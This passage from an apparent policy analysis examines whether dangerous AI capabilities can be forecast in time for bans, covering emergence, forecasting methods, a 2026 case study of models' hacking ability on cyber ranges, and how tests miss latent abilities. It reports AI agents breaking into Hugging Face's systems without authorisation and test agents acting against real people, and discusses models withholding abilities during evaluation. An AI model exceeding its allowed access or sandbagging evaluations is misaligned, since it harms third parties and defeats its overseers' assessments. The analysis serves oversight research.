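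A flat score can also lead experts to the wrong explanation. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or its training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing with the same general type of architecture and much more computation.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from the scoring. Language models produce text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word or a digit. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and p rises smoothly as models grow. If the scoring rule gives a point only when all L tokens of the answer are right, the expected score is about p^L, the same formula as for the 50-step task. If the rule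 instead counts the wrong tokens, the expected count is about L(1 − p), which falls smoothly.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested how the scoring method affected GPT-3's apparent jump in ability on multiplication and addition problems. When they scored the same answers by the number of edits needed to correct each one, instead of all-or-nothing, the jump became a gradual rise. Setting more problems also showed that even the smallest models scored above chance, but too rarely for a short test to detect. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave a point if the right option was the model's first choice, by however small a margin. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a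 harsh enough score.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They checked six BIG-Bench tasks using loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the correct text, and found that it improved even in small models whose scores were still flat. But they could not use loss to predict where scores would rise sharply. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the objection fully explained away emergence.

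Later work supports those scientists in some cases. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored two large sets of exam questions using a continuous measure, the probability that a model gave to the right answer. Performance still began to improve only once the model's loss on its training text fell below a certain point. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also found jumps under a continuous score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all. Researchers have since observed sharp transitions in continuous scores and in models' internal representations during a single training run.

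Chance can also make a capability seem to appear suddenly. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models trained on addition that differed only in their random starting conditions. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that could add longer numbers than those used in training and one that could not. Progress across a series of ever larger models could therefore look smooth or abrupt, depending on which cluster each model fell into. A company that trains its largest model only once cannot see this spread, and a weak result from its last model may be little help in predicting how the next will perform.

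Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about every case, a regulator still has to know which smooth score to watch before the jump. In arithmetic the choice is easy, because an answer with four digits out of five right is visibly close. Partial credit for a cyberattack is much less obvious, because an exploit that nearly works achieves nothing for the attacker. Snell and colleagues make the related point that the quantity policymakers care about may itself be discontinuous. After a jump, someone can usually search through many possible scores and find one that had been rising all along, but that is poor evidence that anyone could have picked it out in advance.

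A given task may also have no score that improves smoothly with scale. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). In the rest, results were noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, went up and down, or improved suddenly. Small differences in method also mattered. On one test of common sense, models improved steadily in one research project but not in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues drew on only two projects and acknowledge that better techniques may make forecasting more reliable.

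Their results bear on OpenAI's preference for basing limits on ability on perplexity, a rescaled form of loss. They found that changing only the text used to compute perplexity could reverse which of two training datasets appeared better. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what small models reveal about large ones, reports the more encouraging result that loss corresponds closely to ability across changes in scale and architecture, as long as the training data stay the same. That might help a company track its own models, but laboratories would still be hard to compare because each trains on different data.

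### Gaps between tests

Even a good test gives no warning between runs. Suppose a safety margin is wide enough for twelve months at the current rate of progress, and a company tests every six months. If a model crosses the warning level just after a test, nobody notices for almost six months. Depending on when the crossing happens, the company has between six and twelve months left when it finds out. If a new training method doubles the rate of progress, the margin lasts only six months, and the company has between zero and six months left.

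The arrival of reasoning models shows that this can happen. Until late 2024, most progress came from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers also train reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 was an early example, to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) based their forecasts almost entirely on the older kind of model and warned that the change might make those forecasts too low. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a single scale of ability, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

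*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) measured one effect of such a change. Judges estimated how capable models were by comparing records of their work. Judges calibrated on models from before the reasoning era underestimated the mathematical ability of early 2025 models. For a ban, underestimating ability is worse than overestimating it, and the error was concentrated in a subject where the new method helped most.

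Testing partly trained versions of a model shortens the gap between tests. Scheduling tests by the amount of computation used since the last one, instead of by the calendar, also shortens it, but a more efficient training method would make that schedule too slow as well. A sensible rule would probably require new tests whenever a developer changes the training method, however recent the last tests were.

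### Transfer from general skills

Developers rarely try to train the abilities that a ban forbids. They train models to write code, use tools and solve problems, and a dangerous ability may develop as a side effect. The hacking skill of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, discussed in the next section, may be an example.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that different abilities are closely correlated across models. They compared 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. A single general factor accounted for nearly 80% of the differences between models, and three factors for about 97%. Scores on these tests also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, acting over many rounds instead of answering one question, and the programming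 scores contributed much of that prediction. The models are now old, and the agents of 2024 were weak, but the result is still relevant to a ban because a developer who works only on general skills should expect gains in tasks that nobody practised.

Transfer adds to the worry that a list of named dangers leaves out all the others. Wei and colleagues observed that people probably do not know all the tasks a language model can perform from a prompt.

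However, if abilities rise together, a general score gives some warning of each. The further a single ability can stray from the average, the weaker that warning is. Pimpale and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of BIG-Bench in which training computation predicted average performance across tasks but not performance on individual ones. Red lines concern individual abilities, so a regulator who relied on a general index would know roughly when a dangerous ability might appear, but not which one.

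### Tests that reach their ceiling

A test saturates when models score so close to the maximum that further progress barely raises their scores. Forecasters usually assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability grows. On the standard version of that curve, a gain in ability that raises a score from 50% to 73% would raise a score of 98.2% to only 99.3%. On a test of a few hundred questions, the second increase would be hard to tell from luck, even though the models had improved just as much.

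Proxy tests are especially likely to become too easy for new models, because they are designed to be easier than the dangerous task. Once every new model passes a proxy test, it can no longer measure how far the models are from being able to do the dangerous task. The company can then treat each new model as possibly having the banned capability, which is expensive, or build a harder test, which takes time. Models keep improving while the company builds the test, so their first results on it may look like a sudden jump.

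*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tries to measure models on a common scale. A single test is informative only over a limited range of ability, because weak models all fail it and strong ones all pass. But the ranges of different tests overlap, so if enough models have taken more than one test, a statistical model can place all the tests and models on the same scale. By this measure, the most capable models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The scale needs at least one test that the strongest models have not yet mastered, and such tests are hardest to build for the most dangerous abilities.

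Another approach is to extract more information from a test that models have already mastered. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, judges read the full transcripts of models' attempts, not just the final answers, to decide which of two models was more capable. Two models with the same near-perfect score can differ in how they reached it, and the transcripts contained enough information to predict ability elsewhere. Pairwise comparison was also the only procedure whose errors did not grow as models moved further beyond those used for calibration. However, it underestimated the early reasoning models, which is a reason to use it alongside harder tests.

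### AI that speeds up AI research

In all the cases so far, better measurement would recover at least some of the lost warning. Faster research is harder to deal with because it can cut the warning time even if every test is accurate. A safety margin provides time equal to its width divided by the rate of progress, so that time will shrink if AI systems speed up progress by taking over part of the work of building their successors.

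The fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement would use up a margin meant to last twelve months in about ten weeks. A government that needed nine months to respond would have needed a margin almost four times as wide.

People disagree about whether research will speed up this much. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave lectures on the subject in 2026. He expects much faster gains in ability within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research as he thinks it has already automated mathematics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lists the same possibility among the reasons its own projection might fail, along with a slowdown in the growth of training computation, which would have the opposite effect. Forecasts fitted to past progress can't settle the disagreement,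 because they assume that the conditions behind the trend will last.

A sensible precaution is to state a safety margin in units of ability and recalculate its length in months whenever the measured rate of progress changes. The recalculation must be quick, because an acceleration that takes three months to confirm could use up a ten-week margin in that time.

### Methods for forecasting abilities

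Researchers have tried to predict abilities before they appear. Their methods differ in the information they require and how far ahead they can predict.

The observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues start from a shortage of data. One developer's family of models may have only three to five members, and with so few points spread over a huge range of computation, a steep but smooth curve can look like a jump. Ruan and colleagues therefore pooled many families, using two relationships. Within a family f, general ability S rises with the logarithm of training computation C:

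S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

Across all families, the error rate E on a harder task follows an S-shaped curve in S:

σ⁻¹(E) ≈ β·S + α

Here σ⁻¹ straightens the S-shaped curve into a line, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Families differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into general ability.

For the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent, the pooled results followed a smooth curve, and models scoring only slightly above chance were often enough to locate the steep part. The formulas they published in May 2024 also held up well that September, when they checked them against 20 newer models, the largest of which was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

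The method needs the stronger model's scores on ordinary tests before it can predict its score on a harder one, so in this form it mostly estimates one kind of test result from another. That could still spare a regulator an expensive or hazardous test. But the method has to be fitted to models that have at least some success on the harder task, and it covers only simple prompting and basic scaffolds.

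Snell and colleagues worked on the more difficult case, in which every existing model is still guessing. They found that fine-tuning, a short course of further training on examples of a task, makes improvement begin in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that more examples move the starting point further. Their formula for the shift is

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of examples, E(D) is the loss at which improvement begins, and k, α and C are constants to be fitted. (E and C have different meanings here from those in the observational laws.) By fitting the curve and then following it back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, they could estimate when untuned models would begin to succeed.

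They fitted the formula to partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against related models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows the largest gap in training computation across which the predictions succeeded. The last column converts each gap into time, using a 2022 estimate, cited by Pimpale and colleagues, that the computation in large training runs doubles about every nine months.

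| Task | Computation ahead | Approximate time ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 4.3 times | 19 months |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 3.9 times | 18 months |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) | 2.3 times | 11 months |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times | 8 months |

A government that needs nine months to respond would have ample time in the first two cases, barely enough in the third and too little in the last. Faster growth in computation or better training methods would shorten all four warning times. Snell and colleagues contrast their results with a prediction by OpenAI that spanned a thousandfold gap, but OpenAI was predicting abilities the smaller models already had to some degree.

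They also tried a harder programming test, on which every Llama 2 model scored almost nothing. The formula predicted that improvement would start at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

Applying the method to a dangerous ability would require collecting worked examples of the dangerous task and training a model on them, which would produce a small version of the thing the ban forbids. Snell and colleagues also suspect that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. They do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change that more training would have brought anyway, or brings out an ability that the small model already has. If a few hundred examples bring out an existing ability, the forecast is also evidence of a latent capability.

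Since 2025, research has come closer to addressing when a capability will appear, which is what a regulator would ask. Pimpale and colleagues tested six ways of predicting test scores on a set of 38 models, using earlier results to forecast later ones. Once they added an intermediate measure of general ability, release date was a better starting point than training computation. In February 2025 they used a version of this method to forecast scores on three tests of agents. For Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, they expected a score of 55% in January 2026 with a simple scaffold and 66% with the best available ones.

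The forecasts became much less certain the further ahead they went. Agents were forecast to match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, around December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide for a regulator to set a deadline by. The dates also depended on elicitation. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, agents with the best scaffolds were forecast to reach 90% around March 2026, and agents with a simple scaffold in January 2028. A forecast based on lightly elicited models could therefore put the date nearly two years too late, even if the trend behind it was right.

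*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates a ceiling instead of an average. The ceiling is the score that only a small share of models trained with a given amount of computation exceed. This is more useful for enforcing a ban, because a single unusually capable model is enough to cross a prohibited threshold. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, ceilings fitted to models from one period also held for the next generation of open-weight models, and the share of models scoring below them was within two percentage points of the intended share. This is the most stable of the recent results, but it covers ordinary academic tests, and a developer with a new training method could still exceed the ceiling.

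Other researchers look for early signs of an ability within a single training run, where the ability may appear abruptly even though loss falls smoothly. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) pays particular attention to false alarms, which the model of testing by Bova and colleagues left out. The study includes runs in which an ability could never appear because the researchers had removed the necessary data or changed the architecture, so any alarm in those runs was false. The researchers also registered each step publicly before collecting the data for it. Such an alarm would come late for a government, but it could be useful to a company that can stop its own training run within a day.

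Some failures are too rare to show up in a test of ordinary size. If a model gives dangerous help once in a million requests, a test with a thousand requests will almost certainly find nothing, but ten million requests from users will produce about ten cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how such risks grow with use. It measures how likely each test request is to produce the behaviour, then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to the worst request among the many more that users would send. This works only if the test requests resemble what people will later ask, which is doubtful when someone is deliberately searching for requests that get dangerous help.

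All these methods depend on the public record of past results, and *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found that this record contains less evidence than it appears to. The project set out to forecast milestones in AI ability but became an audit of the evidence. Few entries gave both a system's ability and the resources that went into it. New versions of a test sometimes changed the scale, and many observations came from a few sources. Two forecasts may therefore agree because they rest on the same few measurements, and a regulator who counted them as independent warnings would be overconfident.

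## Hacking ability in 2026 as a test of sudden crossing

Hacking is the best recent case for testing whether a dangerous ability can arrive with too little warning. Companies and a government institute measured hacking ability repeatedly during 2026, and one company declared that a model had crossed a threshold the company had published beforehand. The evidence covers two skills that are easy to confuse. Vulnerability discovery is finding a flaw in software, and exploit development is turning a flaw into a working attack, such as one that runs the attacker's commands on the victim's computer.

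### Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could start repairing their software before similar models became widely available. A month earlier, the company had written that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In internal tests, Opus 4.6 almost never developed an exploit by itself.

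*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared how well Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of Firefox 147 that runs JavaScript. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181, and in 29 more cases it gained control of the processor's registers, an intermediate stage. The paper doesn't give exact numbers of attempts, so success rates can't be calculated, but the difference is far too large to be luck. The target was easier than a real browser because it lacked the process sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer.

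Anthropic also regularly runs its models against about 1,000 open-source projects, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. It grades the worst crash a model can cause from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 caused between 250 and 275 crashes at the lowest two tiers and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the lowest two tiers, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5, all on fully patched software. Complete takeovers rose from none to ten while basic crashes only slightly more than doubled, as one would expect of a task in which every step must succeed. Earlier results gave no sign of this jump, since Opus 4.6 and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 had scored almost the same.

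Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and they attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, a developer could have built this model while obeying a rule against training models to hack.

The Firefox comparison is a version of the older-model check, and the near-total failure of Opus 4.6 suggests that the ability was new. A
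 second case complicates this. Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system with no human help after the first request, but an independent security company had already shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw with a person guiding it. The older model therefore had a good part of the skill, and Mythos Preview added the ability to work without that guidance. This would be a crossing under a ban on autonomous attacks, but under a ban on helping human attackers, the crossing might have come earlier.

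Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them from outside the machine.

### A 32-step attack and a faster trend

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before release, also tested Mythos Preview. One of AISI's cyber ranges, or simulated computer networks, is The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

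A regulator who counted only finished attacks would have seen a jump from zero to 30%, while one who counted steps would have seen a rise from half to about two-thirds. If the regulator had agreed beforehand to treat half the steps as a warning, Opus 4.6 would have triggered it. Anthropic released that model in February, so counting steps would have helped only a little, giving at most about two months' notice of Mythos Preview. The test range also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

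Within weeks, AISI received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that the new checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had failed to finish Cooling Tower. A rule requiring only one round of tests per named model would have missed the difference. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, so a second company had caught up with Anthropic's April result.

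AISI also measures time horizons, meaning the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, using a reliability of 80%, it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Suppose a ban's safety margin is a fourfold difference in task length, or two doublings. That margin lasts 16 months at the first rate and a little over nine at the second. A government that needs nine months to act would have seven months to spare under the first estimate and almost none under the second. The February estimate was also internal, so nobody outside AISI could have used it as a warning.

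AISI does not know whether the two models mark a new trend or a one-off break. Its estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single earlier model is left out, so it does not depend heavily on one of them. But the set contains only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. With so few hard tasks, AISI could tell that the new models had beaten the trend but not by how much.

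### The dates of OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI's record is easier to date because the company rates each model against the High and Critical levels of its framework. On 10 December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) warned that the scores of the company's models on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden text, had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. OpenAI would therefore plan as though each new model could reach High. The first model it treated as High, GPT-5.3-Codex, followed on 5 February 2026. It later gave the same rating to others, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

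OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August. The night before, after a few days of tests on an unreleased model called Astra, the company had concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It gathered more evidence before declaring Astra Critical on 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but its training data might have included those flaws. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did far better on this set than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In tests led by human experts, it also built complete attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), issued for the release, is dated 3 September.

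A Critical rating requires protections while a model is still in development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its tightened controls, which included isolated test environments and restricted network access. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking. OpenAI separately suspended some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The attack was unauthorised, and OpenAI noticed it only afterwards. The company kept a large training run for a future version of Astra on hold until 28 August.

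Every leading OpenAI model from February to the summer had a High rating, so the rating showed that Critical might come next but not how soon. In Grabo's terms, it was strategic warning. The reading of 7 August was tactical warning at best, because the model already existed and some of the work on it lacked the controls that OpenAI now thought necessary.

### The range that was meant to last

The newest evidence comes from a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate administrative zones, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on each machine. AISI did not plant a route through the network. The model had to gain administrative control of the research zone without being told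 how.

On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* counts 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

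Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI staff had spent five months building the range and that a model solved it the first time they used it. The prediction was wrong, and a ban needs forecasts of roughly this kind.

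A mistake in the network's configuration weakens the result. It let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so the test was easier than the one AISI had made its prediction about. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, so the mistake is a poor explanation for the difference between the models. A scaffold better suited to Sol might have narrowed the gap. AISI expects better scaffolds and bigger budgets to improve on its results, but it does not report how much an older model would gain from them.

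The test also left out much of what protects a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network was small, with no human defenders or cloud services. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, who wrote the response, cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The result is also not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

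By the time AISI published, GPT-6 Astra had been out for almost three months. A gap in outside testing may explain part of the delay. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests after an incident, reported in August, in which its test agents took action against real people. It was not ready to resume most testing until around 1 October. OpenAI had already disclosed roughly what Astra could do by rating it Critical, but there was no independent confirmation on a hardened network until December.

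Meanwhile, the number of models at this level had grown. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger TheZvi quotes OpenAI's conclusion that both models meet the Critical threshold for hacking.

### The case against suddenness

On one view, people who followed the subject could see hacking skill rising long before April 2026, and only the exact month was a surprise. Two years earlier, according to AISI, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises. A model first completed one of AISI's expert-level exercises in April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview was completing 73% of them. OpenAI had also publicly reported that its models' scores had almost tripled in three months.

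The sceptics have a good case on vulnerability discovery. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. The number of serious flaws recorded across 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to find flaws, so the organisations may have found more because they searched harder. In curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Several AI scanners had reportedly already checked curl. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and one start-up claims that even small open models recognise several of those that Anthropic showcased. If so, the crossing in discovery may have happened in an earlier year, and the capability may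 have stayed latent until the publicity around Mythos Preview drew attention to it.

Gary Marcus's May 2026 post *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that Mythos Preview was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests to measure general ability, and cites a graph by the writer Ramez Naam. Later figures from Epoch AI show the best score rising steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024. Where Mythos Preview falls on the trend is disputed. In a discussion on Benjamin Todd's blog, one side observed that the model looked like six months of progress in 2.2 months on Anthropic's own version of the index, and the other replied that both estimates rest on the same data from Anthropic.

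Even if Marcus is right about general ability, hacking ability seems to have jumped. Epoch AI built an index from about fifteen security tests, most of which measure exploit development. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, which means the trend would have reached its score in about November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen no difference between the two models, partly because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several of the tests.

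Marcus also objects that the best-known graph of progress, by the testing organisation METR, counts a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeds half the time. This is a fair complaint about software that a business must rely on, but it matters less for hacking, where an attacker can often try again and needs only one success. The objection is also weaker now, because AISI's trend uses 80% reliability and by December GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy 12 times out of 12.

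The sceptics are therefore right that observers would have expected strong hacking models eventually. But in exploit development, the models arrived months ahead of the trend, and the two direct comparisons with older models, on Firefox and on Zero Energy, both suggest that the models' abilities improved, not just the tests.

### How much warning there was

Most of these crossings have no definite warning time, because developers and regulators had not agreed which reading would count as a warning. The table therefore gives warning times based on several candidate readings. Each crossing date is the latest one that fits the evidence, so the true warning times may be shorter.

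| Line | Reading treated as the warning | Latest date of crossing | Longest possible warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing serious exploits unaided | First success on an expert-level exercise, April 2025 | 7 April 2026 | 12 months |
| Writing serious exploits unaided | OpenAI's public warning, 10 December 2025 | 7 April 2026 | 118 days |
| Writing serious exploits unaided | Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | About 1 month |
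| OpenAI's Critical level | First model treated as High, 5 February 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 208 days |
| OpenAI's Critical level | Critical not ruled out, 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 25 days |
| Taking over a hardened network unaided | Mythos Preview finishes the 32-step range, April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | About 5 months |

Astra probably already had the Critical ability when OpenAI tested it in early August. If so, the 208 days drop to about six months and the 25 days drop to zero.

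For a government that needs nine months to act, the warning was too short in every row except the first, so those crossings were unwarned. The warning in the first row was a single success on an expert-level exercise in April 2025. A regulator who had acted on it would have halted development about a year before the ability arrived, on evidence that most people would have found weak at the time, even though it looks like the right signal to act on in hindsight.

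Software makers need less time than governments, but the margins are still small. Anthropic allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw to a program's maintainers and publishing the details. If repairs take about that long, OpenAI's December warning came 17 days too late for defenders to finish one round of repairs before Mythos Preview. The warning for hardened networks left about two weeks to spare. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found.

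AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, and models took about as long to get from first completing the 32-step range to being able to solve the new one. At this pace, an institute that starts on a harder test only when a model beats the old one will finish the new test about when a model can beat it.

A company that can stop a training run within a week would have had enough warning in every row, unless it counted only the reading of 7 August and Astra had already crossed. OpenAI's case is therefore partly about preparation, which falls under premise 5, that someone acts in time. OpenAI had known since February that its models were at the High level, and it strengthened its safeguards against misuse with each launch. Yet in August some of the internal work on Astra still lacked the controls the company wanted for such a model. OpenAI took 25 days from its first announcement to decide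 that the safeguards were good enough for release. If it had begun the same work when it first rated a model High, it could have finished by early March.

A government that misses the crossing has one more deadline, the date when anybody can download a model with the same ability. AISI estimates that open-weight models now match the hacking ability of closed ones after four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. A response that took nine months would miss this deadline too, even if it began on the day of the crossing.

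## How standard tests miss abilities that a model has

A model can fail a test of an ability it has, so OpenAI treats its test results as lower bounds on what a model can do. This is a serious problem for a ban on dangerous capabilities, which permits a model on the grounds that it lacks them.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that failing a test is not strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely a model with the ability would have been to pass. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the model then fails a test for it. If a model with the ability would pass 90% of the time, the observer's estimate should drop to 9%. If it would pass only 10% of the time, the estimate should drop only to 47%. Karnofsky's rule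 treats failing an easy test as evidence that a model would also fail a limit eval. It has the same weakness, because a model can fail the easy test for reasons unrelated to ability.

### Four states behind the same low score

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if it would do so with some reasonable prompt. A prompt is reasonable if it does not itself supply the ability. For a model translating single words from French, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt containing a French–English dictionary is not. An ability is hidden from a tester if the model possesses it but the tester doesn't know a prompt that brings it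 out.

A model that scores close to zero on a dangerous task may be in any of four states.

| State | Why the score is low | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The model cannot do the task | Substantial further training |
| Refused | Safety training makes the model decline | A version without that training |
| Unelicited | The prompts, tools, budget or number of attempts were inadequate | Better elicitation |
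| Withheld | The model does worse in tests than it would elsewhere | Training on correct examples of the task, in most experiments so far |

A model meets a limit on ability only if it lacks the ability, and refusing to use an ability meets at most a limit on behaviour. A latent capability is an ability that a test did not bring out but that would take little effort to bring out. Refusal and failure to bring out an ability can also occur in the same test, as when a model refuses half the tasks and fails the rest because its tools are poor.

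Fine-tuning can teach a model a skill as well as reveal one it already had, which makes it hard to tell an absent ability from an unelicited one. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), fine-tuning raised the score of an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters from 2.0% to 7.7% on a set of hacking exercises, with one attempt at each. Those scores alone aren't enough to determine how much of the gain came from abilities the model already had. Greenblatt and colleagues avoid the question by counting only abilities that a prompt can bring out. This covers misuse through a company's own service, but not misuse by people who have the weights, since it matters little to them whether fine-tuning revealed a skill or taught it.

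### How many attempts a test needs

Testers can miss an ability by stopping too early. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the model fails all n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate compatible with n failures, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest compatible success rate | Chance of missing a model that succeeds 1% of the time |
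|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 95% |
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |

A model that fails a task ten times in a row might still have a success rate of about one in four. If its success rate is 1%, it will fail all ten attempts in a test, and so appear harmless, about nine times in ten, but someone who lets it try 500 times has a more than 99% chance of getting at least one success.

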